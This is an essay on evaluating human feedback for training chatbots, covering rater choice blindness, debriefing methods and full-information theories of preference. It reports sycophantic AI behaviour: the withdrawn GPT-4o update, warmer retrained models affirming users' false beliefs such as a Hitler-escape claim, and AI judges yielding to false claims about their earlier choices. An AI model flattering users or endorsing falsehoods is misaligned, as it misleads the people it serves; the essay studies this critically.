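In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering, and withdrew it within days. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) lists OpenAI among the companies that have reversed such changes after public concern. OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that before the company decided to release the update, the small number of users who had tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly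 off.

The experts' doubts may differ from the users' ratings because the experts had better information. Somebody who tests a model on many questions can see that it praises nearly everything, while a user who receives one warm reply has no way of knowing this. But the experts may also have applied a stricter standard to the same behaviour, so the difference can't simply be treated as one between naive and informed judgments.

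The public complaints don't settle the matter either, because we don't know whether the people who complained had liked the update at first. If they hadn't, it may be that a minority disliked the new behaviour from the start and no one changed their mind. To find out, OpenAI could have shown users who had liked the update how the updated model responded to other people, and asked them to rate it again.

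According to OpenAI, the update also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the influence of the signals that were keeping sycophancy in check. If so, naive approval affected both the training and the decision to release the model. The problem already existed before the update, since the supportive replies in the preprint by Cheng and colleagues came from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o.

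### Facts and personal advice

Testing whether a liking for flattery survives information is simplest when the flattery concerns a fact. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher retrained five models to sound warmer. The warmer models made 10 to 30% more mistakes on topics such as medical advice and conspiracy claims. They were also about 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when users expressed distress. Models retrained to sound colder were as accurate as the originals.

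In one example, a user said they thought Hitler had escaped to Argentina in 1945. The warm model replied that many people believed this and that declassified documents supported the idea, though without definitive proof. The original model said he had killed himself in Berlin on 30 April 1945. A researcher could show raters the historical evidence and see whether those who liked the warm reply still did. The researcher could also offer them a warm reply with the correct date of death, since a rater who picks the false version may only have wanted a friendly tone.

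Personal advice rarely has such a clear answer. Cheng and colleagues used Reddit's verdicts as their standard for the imagined disputes, but they accept that these may reflect the norms of a particular population. Raters who see a Reddit verdict learn what other people thought, which may be useful, but not whether those people were right. A rater who still likes the supportive reply may disagree with Reddit, while one who changes their rating may be going along with the crowd. The participants' own conflicts had no independent verdict, and the chatbot was given only one side.

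Even so, some of the facts behind personal advice can be checked. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention or consider the other person's perspective. A researcher could get that person's account of the quarrel and show it to the rater. The account might be biased too, but it could correct particular errors, such as a false belief about why the friend didn't call.

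Researchers could also show raters what the same chatbot told the other person in the conflict. Naveed and Fain presented 1,591 conflicts to their models from both sides. The ordinary model told both people that they were not at fault in 24.6% of cases, the strongly sycophantic version did so in 62.7%, and the objective version did so in 19.4%. A rater who saw both replies would learn something about the one they had received, and the researcher would not have to decide who was right. The two replies would not always contradict each other, because some quarrels are nobody's fault. But if the chatbot had endorsed incompatible accounts of the same events, a rater could no longer reasonably treat its support as impartial.

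Some raters would probably keep their high rating anyway, because they wanted comfort and the chatbot provided it. That would be better evidence of a preference than keeping the rating after seeing a banner. But we still wouldn't know whether they understood that the comfort was based on a one-sided account, or whether they would want the chatbot to comfort the friend in the same way.

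## Asking raters to write down their reasons

If a rater still prefers the warm answer after learning the date of the Constitution, a researcher can ask for a written reason, or rationale. A rater who writes "The statistics support it" has probably made a mistake if the model invented the statistics, as it did in Wen and colleagues' example about open-access journals. The reason "It was kind" suggests a preference, provided the rater also knows that the answer's date is wrong.

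Written reasons also help predict which raters will switch answers. Raters who chose the warm answer because it "gets the history right" should switch more often after learning the date than raters who chose it because it was kind. If both groups switch equally often, the reasons they gave don't explain their choices well.

### Collecting and checking reasons

If researchers ask for a reason after the verdict, raters already have a choice to defend. If they ask for it first, raters have to think before choosing, which may improve their judgment but makes them less like ordinary raters, who often choose without much thought. Including a group that gives no reasons would show how much writing them changes the verdicts. A study that later tells raters the truth about an answer should collect reasons both before and after doing so. If a rater first praises the answer's accuracy and then, after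 learning that it is wrong, praises its kindness, they may only be defending their original choice.

Raters can give their reasons in free text or by ticking boxes. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an Nvidia dataset whose guidelines use both. The boxes include "Contains incorrect information" and "Key information is missing", and raters also explain their choice in one or two sentences. Boxes are easy to count, but they prompt raters to look for errors they might have overlooked, and these guidelines have no box for kindness. Free text can contain reasons nobody anticipated, but a rater who doesn't mention an error may have missed it or thought it unimportant. It seems best to ask for free text before showing the boxes.

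The researchers then sort the reasons into categories (coding), preferably with two coders who don't know what information each rater had.

| Stated reason | What to check | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "The statistics support it" | Whether the statistics are in the answer, and whether they are real | A mistake if they are invented |
| "It was kind" | Whether the rater knew about the error | A preference if the rater did |
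| "It was shorter" | Whether the instructions told raters to favour short answers | A preference or mere obedience |
| "Good response" | Nothing | Too vague to interpret |

A rater can be wrong about what an answer says as well as about the world. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) quotes a rater who preferred an answer about design software because it made clear that the program Sketch was "designed specifically for iOS". The answer actually said macOS. The rater may have misread it or only mistyped the name, and asking the rater which devices run Sketch would help distinguish the two.

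### What raters say in published datasets

An earlier Nvidia dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), was to its creators' knowledge the first open general-purpose collection of preferences with human-written justifications. Three to five raters judged each pair of answers on a scale from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other. Their justifications averaged about 100 words. The researchers used a language model to check which topics appeared in 6,618 justifications, one for each pair.

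| Topic | Share of justifications |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness or understanding | 77.5% |
| Correctness or completeness | 61.4% |
| Coherence or clarity | 30.3% |
| Length | 23.6% |
| Truthfulness | 16.0% |
| Friendliness | 1.4% |
| Empathy | 0.5% |
| Agreement with the user's stated views | 0.3% |

The 61.4% for correctness overstates how often raters cared about truth, because it includes complaints that something was missing. The model found truthfulness in only 16.0% of the justifications and informativeness in 63.7%. The result also depends on the method of counting, since a search for words such as "accurate" and "incorrect" found correctness in only 12.9% of the same justifications.

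Raters rarely cited friendliness or flattery, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that their instructions kept raters focused on substance. Another possible explanation is that raters learned which reasons were acceptable. The instructions ranked adherence to the user's request first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. A rater who liked an answer because it was soothing would have had an incentive to write that it was clear.

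The later dataset contains 40,476 pairs judged by more than 6,400 people. A keyword search found words about correctness in 49.4% of its justifications, coherence in 49.5% and length in 31.2%. These shares are much higher than the earlier keyword counts, even though the justifications are shorter, so the difference is probably partly due to how the keywords were counted. Comparisons within the dataset are safer, and there correctness came up more often for science and technology questions (62.4%) and for code (55.1%).

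Here too, the instructions shaped what raters wrote. They told raters to avoid first-person statements such as "I think that...", which makes it awkward to express a personal preference. They also told raters to slightly favour the shorter answer in a tie, so a rater may cite brevity without caring about it.

Raters in the earlier dataset disagreed a good deal, with an agreement score of 0.489 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues then kept only the three most similar verdicts on each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart, which raised agreement to 0.843. They also removed the 22% of remaining pairs whose average verdict was close to a tie, which raised it to 0.878. Much of this rise was bound to happen, because they kept only the most similar verdicts. The later dataset's agreement of 0.890 was also measured after filtering.

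For the later dataset, Wang and colleagues explain that a large disagreement suggests either that the task was too subjective or that raters missed something important. Comparing naive and informed judgments is meant to separate these two explanations, so a researcher studying mistakes would want to keep the pairs with large disagreements and read the raters' justifications. The filter would remove a pair like the two answers about the Constitution, where some raters might favor kindness and others accuracy.

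### When the stated reason did not drive the choice

People can sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with their choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recounts the classic evidence. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position. Instead, they described differences between the stockings. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and confidently explained choices they had never made, an effect called choice blindness.

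Position may also affect how raters judge AI answers. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters favoured the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. This might be because stronger models supplied more of the second answers, but if position did influence the raters, they would be unlikely to mention it in their justifications.

Wu tested choice blindness in the kind of task used for RLHF. Fifty people from Prolific each chose the better answer in 20 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. For ten of the pairs, they then had to justify their choice on a new page that showed only one answer, labeled as their choice. On four of those pages, the answer shown was the one they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

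Wu used language models to work out which answer each justification described, and checked the results manually.

| What the justification described | Number of swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 (9%) |
| The answer the person had really chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| The rejected answer shown on the page | 42 (21%) |
| Neither answer in particular, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 (35.5%) |

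One participant, comparing two answers to the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star, chose the one that explained the connection with Venus. The next page showed the rejected answer, which claimed that Lucifer was a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", so that praise can't have been the reason for the choice.

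Of the 111 justifications that described a particular answer without mentioning a swap, 62% described the answer the person had really chosen. Wu suggests that these participants implicitly remembered their choice. They may also have written from memory without reading the new page, which would explain why they missed the swap. The other 42 justifications described the answer that had been swapped in. These are the clearest evidence of invented reasons, and they account for 21% of the swaps rather than 91%.

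A swap counted as noticed only if the participant wrote that the page displayed the wrong answer. Nine people who never wrote this described the swapping in a later questionnaire, bringing the share who showed some awareness to 40%. Some of these nine may have noticed at the time and said nothing, while others may have realised only when asked.

The experiment does not show that 91% of preference labels are arbitrary. The swap came after the choice, so it did not alter the recorded verdict, and Wu did not ask anyone to judge the pairs again. The participants' choices matched the original HH-RLHF labels 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so many pairs were probably close calls. People may easily forget which of two similar, unfamiliar texts they picked and still pick the same one the next day. Professional annotation tools also often keep both answers on screen, which should make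 a swap easier to notice.

Repeated judgments test stability more directly, and Wu lists them as future work. The inconsistent PRISM scores for "Hello" are evidence of this kind. So are the scores of 47 and 1 that Ghafouri and colleagues found for the same faulty response. They suspect that the annotator who gave it 47 had not read it.

Wu also tested how unreliable labels affect a reward model by reversing some of the HH-RLHF labels at random before training. Reversing 10% lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. But the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers halved when Wu reversed about 16% of the labels for a small model, or 33% for a larger one. With half the labels reversed, choosing the highest-scoring of 64 answers was no better than choosing at random, which is unavoidable because such labels contain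 no information.

A halved gap makes the reward model less confident, but the model still ranks the same answer first. Suppose 70 of 100 raters choose the warm answer about the Constitution, and somebody reverses a random sixth of the votes. The warm answer would still win with about 63 votes, and its lead in the Bradley–Terry formula would fall from 0.85 to 0.55.

Errors had a larger effect when they were concentrated in close calls. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels on which the reward model was least certain, the small model changed its preferred answer in 40% of test pairs, twice as many as after random reversals. This test exaggerates the effect of unstable raters, who would reverse only some of their close calls.

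Replacing people with AI judges did not solve the problem. Wu told 15 language models, in a calm tone, that they had chosen the answer they had actually rejected. Nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. When Wu removed the models' earlier reasoning from the conversation, four models accepted it significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Most models also gave in when Wu reported their choice correctly but urged them to reconsider, at a median rate of 91.4%.

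### Testing reasons against choices

Since people can misreport their reasons, researchers need to check whether the feature a rater named affects the verdict. They can do this by changing only that feature. If a rater chose the warm answer "because it was kind", the researcher can replace the reassurance with neutral text of the same length, keep the 1776 date, and see whether similar raters still choose that answer over the plain one. If the researcher only deleted the reassurance, any shift in raters' choices could reflect a preference for longer answers.

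Testing every reason this way would take many experiments. An easier first step is to fit a statistical model of which features predict the labels. *Inverse Constitutional AI* uses a language model to propose readable principles from pairs of answers and their labels. Movva and colleagues developed another method, which works in three steps.

The method first converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to describe the result with 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A language model then reads pairs with high values of a feature and names it, for example "uses emojis". Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to the choice:

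P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

Here σ converts a number into a probability, α is a constant, β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice, and γ does the same for length. A feature's value is positive when answer A has more of it and negative when answer B does.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features scored 0.672 at predicting choices, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. Refusing the user's request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, and emphasising sustainability lowered it by 34 points in Community Alignment.

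Some Community Alignment raters had explained their choices, but the method did not use their explanations. An AI judge found that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for features chosen at random. This suggests that raters often describe real differences between the answers, but it is weaker evidence that those differences explain their choices. A feature is active when the two answers differ on it, whether or not it predicts the choice. The judge also had instructions to ignore direction, so it would count a match even if a rater praised something that usually made answers lose.

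Feature models also have limits. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because their numerical representations were unlikely to capture correctness. Such a model could detect that raters like a confident tone, but not that the confident answer has the wrong date. A researcher studying mistakes would have to add a feature for factual errors by hand. The features are also only correlated with choices, so one may seem to influence raters only because it usually accompanies another that does.

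*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) compared the features people said they used with the features that best explained their choices in a fitted model. The two differed greatly for people whose choices depended on very few features, probably because these people still named more features as relevant. This suggests that a long list of reasons can make a simple choice look more considered than it was.

### A reason that the model does not support

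One rater in the Community Alignment dataset preferred an answer that recommended a historic Barcelona restaurant for its traditional paella, made with organic, locally sourced ingredients. The rater mentioned the local and sustainable sourcing in their explanation. But the pair's most active feature was a culturally specific or international framing, and answers that emphasise sustainability usually lose in this dataset.

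The rater may still have been right about the reason. Movva and colleagues found that answers mentioning sustainability often lost because the mention was irrelevant, as when someone asked for elegant outfits and the answer recommended thrift shopping. Sustainability advice may have been welcome in answer to a question about food. Raters also differ in how they respond to sustainability. Its average effect was −0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.22 between raters, so if the effects follow a bell curve, about 10% of raters favour answers that mention it.

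To find out what matters, a researcher could write four versions of the Barcelona answer: one with both the sourcing and the history and tradition, one with only the sourcing, one with only the history and tradition, and one with neither. A different group of 200 raters would compare each version with the same alternative. The results below are invented.

| | Sourcing included | Sourcing removed |
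|---|---|---|
| History and tradition included | 70% choose it | 67% choose it |
| History and tradition removed | 52% choose it | 49% choose it |

The sourcing adds 3 percentage points and the history and tradition add 18, each with a margin of error of about 7. For these raters as a group, the history and tradition matter much more than the sourcing. But a small average effect could hide a minority who care a lot about sourcing, so the researcher should repeat the test with people who have cited it as a reason for earlier choices. If removing the sourcing makes little difference to them either, telling them that the restaurant imports its ingredients would probably reverse few of their verdicts, unless they object to the false claim itself.

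## Asking raters which of their verdicts they stand by

A rater may keep choosing the warm answer about the Constitution after learning the date, and explain in writing that it was kind. We still don't know whether they think kindness should outweigh accuracy in general, or only liked this answer. To find out, the researcher debriefs the rater, showing them their verdict, the relevant fact and a rule that the verdict implies, such as "When someone is anxious, a comforting answer is better than a plain one, even if it gets a fact wrong." The rater can then keep the verdict, change it or reject the rule.

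A second rating covers only the answer, while a debriefing also covers the standard behind the rater's verdict. Endorsement is the rater's considered approval of that standard.

| | Accepts the rule | Rejects the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the warm answer | An endorsed preference | The rule misstates the rater's reason, or the rater has an unresolved conflict |
| Changes to the plain answer | The rater may have misunderstood the rule or deferred to the researcher | Probably a mistake, unless the rater deferred |

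The standard matters because a reward model applies what it learns from one verdict to many other answers. A rater who would excuse a wrong date in a comforting answer to one panicking speaker may not want a chatbot that routinely comforts people with false information.

Mongin (2019) makes a similar case for experiments on rational choice. He proposes collecting people's reflective judgments as well as their choices, and using those judgments to identify which participants are rational. He argues that if these participants endorse a rule, their endorsement supports the rule in a way that choices alone cannot. He expects this mixture of facts and values to shock many philosophers of science.

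### Arguing people out of a choice

Since the 1960s, decision researchers have debriefed people who break a rule of rational choice to find out whether they made a mistake. The best-known dispute concerns the sure-thing principle, which holds that if two options give the same result in some circumstances, that shared result should not affect the choice between them. The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that leads many people to break this principle. In this version, someone draws one of 100 tickets.

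| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe option | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky option | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, safe option | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Second choice, risky option | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. But within each choice, tickets 12–100 pay the same under either option, and tickets 1–11 have the same payoffs in both choices. Anyone who follows the principle should therefore take the safe option both times or the risky option both times.

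Leonard Savage, the statistician who formulated the principle, broke it when Allais gave him such a problem in 1952. He then changed his answer and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought Savage's original choices were reasonable, because a guaranteed fortune has a special value that disappears when a person will probably win nothing anyway.

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested the two positions in 1974 by giving 29 people hypothetical choices of this kind. People who had broken the principle then read an argument for following it, while people who had followed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. When everyone chose again, few people changed their choices, and breaking the principle remained the most common pattern.

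That sample was small and no money was at stake, but *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites two larger recent experiments with a similar result. In one, 147 people made choices for real money, and 60 broke the principle at first. After reading the argument for it, 32 of the 60 followed it. But 33 of the 87 who had followed it at first broke it after reading the opposing argument, so the number of violations barely changed, from 60 to 61. A researcher who had asked only the 60 to read an argument might have concluded that more than half of the violations were mistakes.

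### Letting people choose between a verdict and a rule

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which rules they accepted before showing them any conflict between those rules and their choices. The 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, considered six standard rules of rational choice. One was transitivity, under which someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose A over C. For each rule, participants decided whether to have it determine a choice or to choose for themselves, knowing that the decision could affect their pay. They also considered six control rules that required the opposite, such as choosing C over A.

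Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, which the researchers had selected to provoke violations. Finally, participants saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict alone. The researchers also tested independence, a rule closely related to the sure-thing principle, on 500 people online.

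| Conflicts with | Left alone | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six standard rules (468 conflicts) | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| All six opposite rules (124) | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |
| Independence, laboratory (96) | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Independence, online (471) | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| The opposite of independence, online (216) | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

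Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as mistakes, because people who could see both the rule and their choices favored the rule. In the laboratory, participants accepted the standard rules about 85% of the time and the opposite rules only about 10% of the time, which helps show that they weren't just obeying whatever rule they saw.

The 37% of conflicts that people left alone are hard to classify, because some participants may have left them alone out of tiredness. Participants left 31% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. But in another version of the experiment, where refusing a rule cost $1 and people faced more conflicts, the share rose from 33% to 65%.

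### Why the results point in different directions

Slovic and Tversky's result suggests that people break the sure-thing principle deliberately, while Nielsen and Rehbeck's overall result suggests that violations are often mistakes. The results differ partly because the 47% combines six rules. For independence alone, the laboratory figure is 34%, and online participants were no more likely to change their choices to fit independence than to fit its opposite.

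Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time. People changed their choices to fit the standard rule significantly more often than to fit its opposite for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the second rule, if you would pick A from A, B and C, you should also pick A when C is unavailable. Bayle and colleagues then tested this second rule on 451 new participants. People who had accepted the rule and broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule.

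The lack of a significant difference for the other four rules doesn't prove that people broke them deliberately. One of the opposite rules had only seven conflicts to compare. Bayle and colleagues also suggest that some rules are too complex for people to recognise their own violations, even after an explanation.

The debriefings also gave people different reasons to reconsider. Slovic and Tversky's participants read someone else's argument against the choice they had just made. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants saw a rule they had already accepted, with no argument for breaking it. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues argue in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) that this made it too easy to side with the rule. They also suspect that the standard rules looked better next to their absurd opposites.

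Herweg and colleagues therefore removed the opposite rules, described each rule as a "choice assistant" and let people revise all the choices related to a rule together, including those that already fitted it. Their main results cover 237 people and four rules, or 948 person-rule pairs. About a quarter of these pairs were violations with a clear interpretation, and they classed 70% of those violations as intentional and 30% as mistakes.

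Herweg and colleagues' results differ from Nielsen and Rehbeck's partly because they counted different people. Suppose 100 people break a rule that 60 of them had accepted. Of those 60, 28 change their choices, 8 drop the rule and 24 leave the conflict alone. The other 40 never accepted the rule and change nothing. Nielsen and Rehbeck examined only conflicts with accepted rules, so they would attribute 28 of the 36 resolved conflicts, or 78%, to mistakes. Herweg and colleagues would also count the 40 as intentional violators, so mistakes would make up 28 of 76 cases, or 37%, again excluding the 24 unresolved conflicts.

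Neither way of counting is clearly right. Leaving out the 40 ignores people who may sincerely reject the rule. But some of them may have refused it only because they like making their own choices, and they could count as intentional violators without changing anything. A study of AI raters should report these groups separately.

### A protocol for model answers

These experiments used lotteries and precisely stated rules, so their percentages don't apply to judgments of chatbot answers. A verdict on a chatbot's answer is consistent with many rules. Someone who chose the warm answer may think comfort matters more than accuracy, or only that getting a date right matters little in a short talk. The researcher can draft the rule from the rater's written reason, if there is one, and let the rater reword it.

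The researcher should also debrief raters who chose the plain answer. If the researcher questions only those who chose the warm answer, those raters will reasonably infer that they got something wrong. Every rater should read one argument for each answer, and the arguments should be similar in length and appear in random order.

The wording should not suggest that consistency is a virtue. Herweg and colleagues report that Nielsen and Rehbeck told participants their choices were inconsistent with a rule, whereas they themselves only told participants what the choice assistant would have picked. "Keep my verdict" should be as prominent as "change my verdict", and the rater should have to select one. If raters can keep a verdict just by clicking "next", those who do so because they are tired will appear to stand by it.

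Researchers should ask raters about the fact before asking whether they stand by their verdict. Nielsen and Rehbeck admit they could not reliably separate people who rejected a rule from people who didn't understand it. In their online experiment, people who did worse on comprehension questions were more likely to accept the opposite rule and to leave conflicts unresolved.

A delay of a day or more between the first verdict and the debriefing gives raters time to become less attached to their choice. They may also forget it, so the screen should show their first verdict and let them say they don't recognise it. The record must be accurate, because Wu's experiment on choice blindness suggests that many would accept a false one. A control group should judge the pair again after the same delay, without the debriefing. To limit fatigue, each rater should go through only a few debriefings in a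 session.

A script for someone who chose the warm answer might read:

> Yesterday you compared two answers to a person who was panicking about a talk on the US Constitution. Our records show that you chose Answer A. Both answers appear below. If you don't remember choosing Answer A, please tell us. Answer A dates the Constitution to 1776, but the correct year is 1787, as Answer B says. Before you continue, please enter the correct year. If you doubt it, tell us why. Some people prefer Answer A because the person needed to calm down and can check the date later. Others prefer Answer B because the person might repeat the wrong date in front of an audience. Would you like to keep Answer A, change to Answer B, or say that you have no preference? Any of these is fine. Some people accept the following rule and others don't: "When someone is anxious, a comforting answer is better than a plain one,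 even if it gets a fact wrong." Would you want a chatbot to follow this rule when it answers you? You can say yes, no or only in some cases, and you can reword the rule. You can now go back and change your choice, your view of the rule, both or neither.

The script for someone who chose the plain answer would use the same facts and arguments but a rule that favours accuracy over comfort.

Many raters will probably accept the rule only in some cases, and the researcher can find out which by testing it on new examples. Someone might accept it for a question about the date of the Constitution but reject it when an anxious patient asks about the dose of a medicine. A rater might also reject the rule because they want an answer that is both warm and correct, which the researcher could offer as a third option.

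Researchers disagree about whether to include opposite rules, which can expose people who agree with anything but may also make the original rule look better. One solution is to show half the raters the rule and the other half its opposite. If 70% accept "comfort matters more than accuracy" and 60% accept "accuracy matters more than comfort", at least 30% of raters would presumably have accepted whichever rule they were shown.

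### Endorsing one thing and choosing another

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from what people choose, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. The two can differ in any system that learns from behaviour. A video service that recommends whatever people watch longest may show them many videos they say they would rather have skipped. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings could learn to give flattery that users enjoy but say they don't want.

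Endorsing a rule did not make people more likely to follow it in any of the lottery experiments.

| | Violations by people who accepted the rule | Violations by people who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Rehbeck, laboratory | 30% | 24% |
| Nielsen and Rehbeck, online | 42% | 39% |
| Bayle and colleagues | 18% | 19% |
| Herweg and colleagues | 41% | 39% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. People may have wanted to follow the rules and failed to notice when they broke them, which is how Nielsen and Rehbeck explain many violations. Or they may have accepted rules that sounded sensible without caring much about them. Some people seem to accept almost any rule. In the experiment by Bayle and colleagues, 78% accepted the standard rule and 51% accepted its opposite, so at least 29% accepted both.

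Even people who change a choice to match a rule may not have thought carefully about it. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, people with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices to fit the independence rule in 36% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17%. People with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% and dropped the rule in 30%. The researchers warn that this is only a correlation. It could mean that less reflective people defer to rules, or that they find rules useful when a choice is difficult.

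Raters probably feel more pressure to give a respectable answer about chatbots than about lotteries. Few people will admit that they would rather hear a comforting falsehood than the truth, even if they keep choosing the falsehood. Their respectable answers would make them appear to value accuracy more than they do.

A list experiment lets raters admit an embarrassing preference without any individual answer giving it away. Half the raters see three harmless statements, such as "I use a chatbot every week", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same three plus "I would sometimes rather be comforted than corrected." If the averages are 1.40 and 1.65, about 25% of raters agree with the added statement. If only 10% say so when asked directly, the 15-point gap suggests that some raters are hiding the preference. But even with 500 raters in each half, the margin of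 error on the 25% estimate could easily be 10 points.

It also helps to attach consequences to the endorsement. Nielsen and Rehbeck did this by letting a rule people had accepted determine their pay. A chatbot developer could offer users a setting that applies the rule they endorsed to their own conversations for a month, then ask whether they want to keep it. Someone who endorsed accuracy only because it sounded respectable might soon switch the setting off. Someone who sincerely wants accurate answers might also switch it off on a bad day, when correction is unpleasant, so the researcher should ask again later, when the user is not in the middle of an upsetting conversation.

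## Deciding whether the informed verdict can serve as the gold standard

A developer who has both naive and informed verdicts on the same answers must decide which to train on. The informed verdict has the advantage that the rater knew more when giving it, but choosing it relies on two separate claims: that informed raters are more accurate about facts, and that their verdicts show what they really want.

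Researchers can check the claim about accuracy. If raters call the 1776 date wrong after reading a note, researchers can compare the date with the Constitution. Similarly, they can test programs and use agreed answers to reading questions. But they have no similar way to check the claim about what raters want, such as whether a rater who switches to the plain answer after learning the date really preferred it.

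Debriefing raters doesn't settle the matter either, because it in effect asks them to choose between their earlier and later verdicts. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, consider how economists should measure welfare when a person's choices conflict. They argue that a choice between choices is just one more choice, made under its own conditions. Anyone who doubts it can ask for a further choice about that one, and there is no logical point at which to stop. The claim about what raters want therefore needs an argument, and philosophers and economists have offered one.

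### The argument from full information

Don Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) starts from everyday cases. A thirsty person no longer wants to drink from a glass after learning it contains poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged changes their mind on learning that he is the defence attorney, not the accused. In both cases the later desire seems better, and the information seems to be the reason.

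Full-information accounts of a person's good generalize from such cases by holding that what is good for you is what you would want if you fully understood your options. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, credits John Stuart Mill with inspiring the idea. Mill compared two things by asking which one a person prefers when fully acquainted with both, leaving moral considerations aside. In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed a version that required only the information available at the time. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, what is good for you is what a fully informed you would want the actual you to want. A fully informed you would not need an answer that gives the date of the Constitution, but would probably want the actual you to have that answer.

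Applied to raters, the argument is that the informed verdict is at least about the actual answer, while someone who chose the warm answer thinking its date was right was approving a version of it with the correct date, which they were never shown.

The philosopher David Enoch objected in 2005 that people who define the good by desires have no reason to correct those desires. If the time were whatever a watch showed, the watch could never be wrong, and we would have no reason to replace its battery. Informing the rater similarly seems to assume a standard that doesn't depend on what the rater wants, which conflicts with defining a good answer as whatever the rater wants.

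Sobel replies that the information is meant to give people an accurate idea of what they are choosing between. He compares it to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester might vary the order of the flavours, make sure the person is equally hungry for each one, and have them cleanse their palate in between. None of this requires the tester to know which flavour ought to win. A study of AI answers can meet the same standard if the researcher decides what information to provide before seeing which verdict it produces.

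### The argument from misunderstood choices

Bernheim and Rangel avoid claims about hidden desires. They distinguish the things a person chooses between from the conditions of the choice, such as how the options are presented. Roughly, a person unambiguously chooses x over y if they never choose y when x is available, under any of the conditions that count. If the person's choices conflict, Bernheim and Rangel accept that those choices give no clear guidance.

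Bernheim and Rangel would exclude a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Suppose someone chooses x after hearing both options described, but chooses y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was too dark to read in, we should go by the choice of x. They also mention American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the street, although the traffic comes from the right. They define a mistake as a choice made under this kind of misunderstanding that conflicts with what the person chooses without it.

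For raters, this means discarding a naive verdict if a simple question shows that the rater had the date wrong, and keeping it if the rater already knew the date. The evidence of misunderstanding has to come from somewhere other than the verdict, because a researcher who discards a verdict for favouring flattery has assumed what the study was supposed to find out.

Bernheim and Rangel are also wary of relying on what a person usually chooses, because people may choose best under rare conditions. That matters here because users rarely learn what was wrong with an answer, so nine naive thumbs-ups need not outweigh one informed thumbs-down. But this approach favors the informed verdict only by excluding the naive one, so it favors neither when two informed verdicts conflict.

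### When information changes the person

Sobel himself had earlier called full-information accounts unworkable in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). His argument concerns whole lives, which a fully informed adviser would have to compare. In *Against utilitarianism*, the blogger Gwern outlines the argument using an adviser who experiences the possible lives one after another. Living the first life may change how the adviser judges the second, but an adviser who forgets each life before starting the next may reach contradictory verdicts.

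The philosopher Connie Rosati raised two related objections, which Norlin (1995) describes in a review of her paper. The first is that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about. For example, a fully informed adviser to someone who freely points out their friends' faults would need empathy to understand how this makes the friends feel. If the person has no empathy, they may not care what the adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-lover would.

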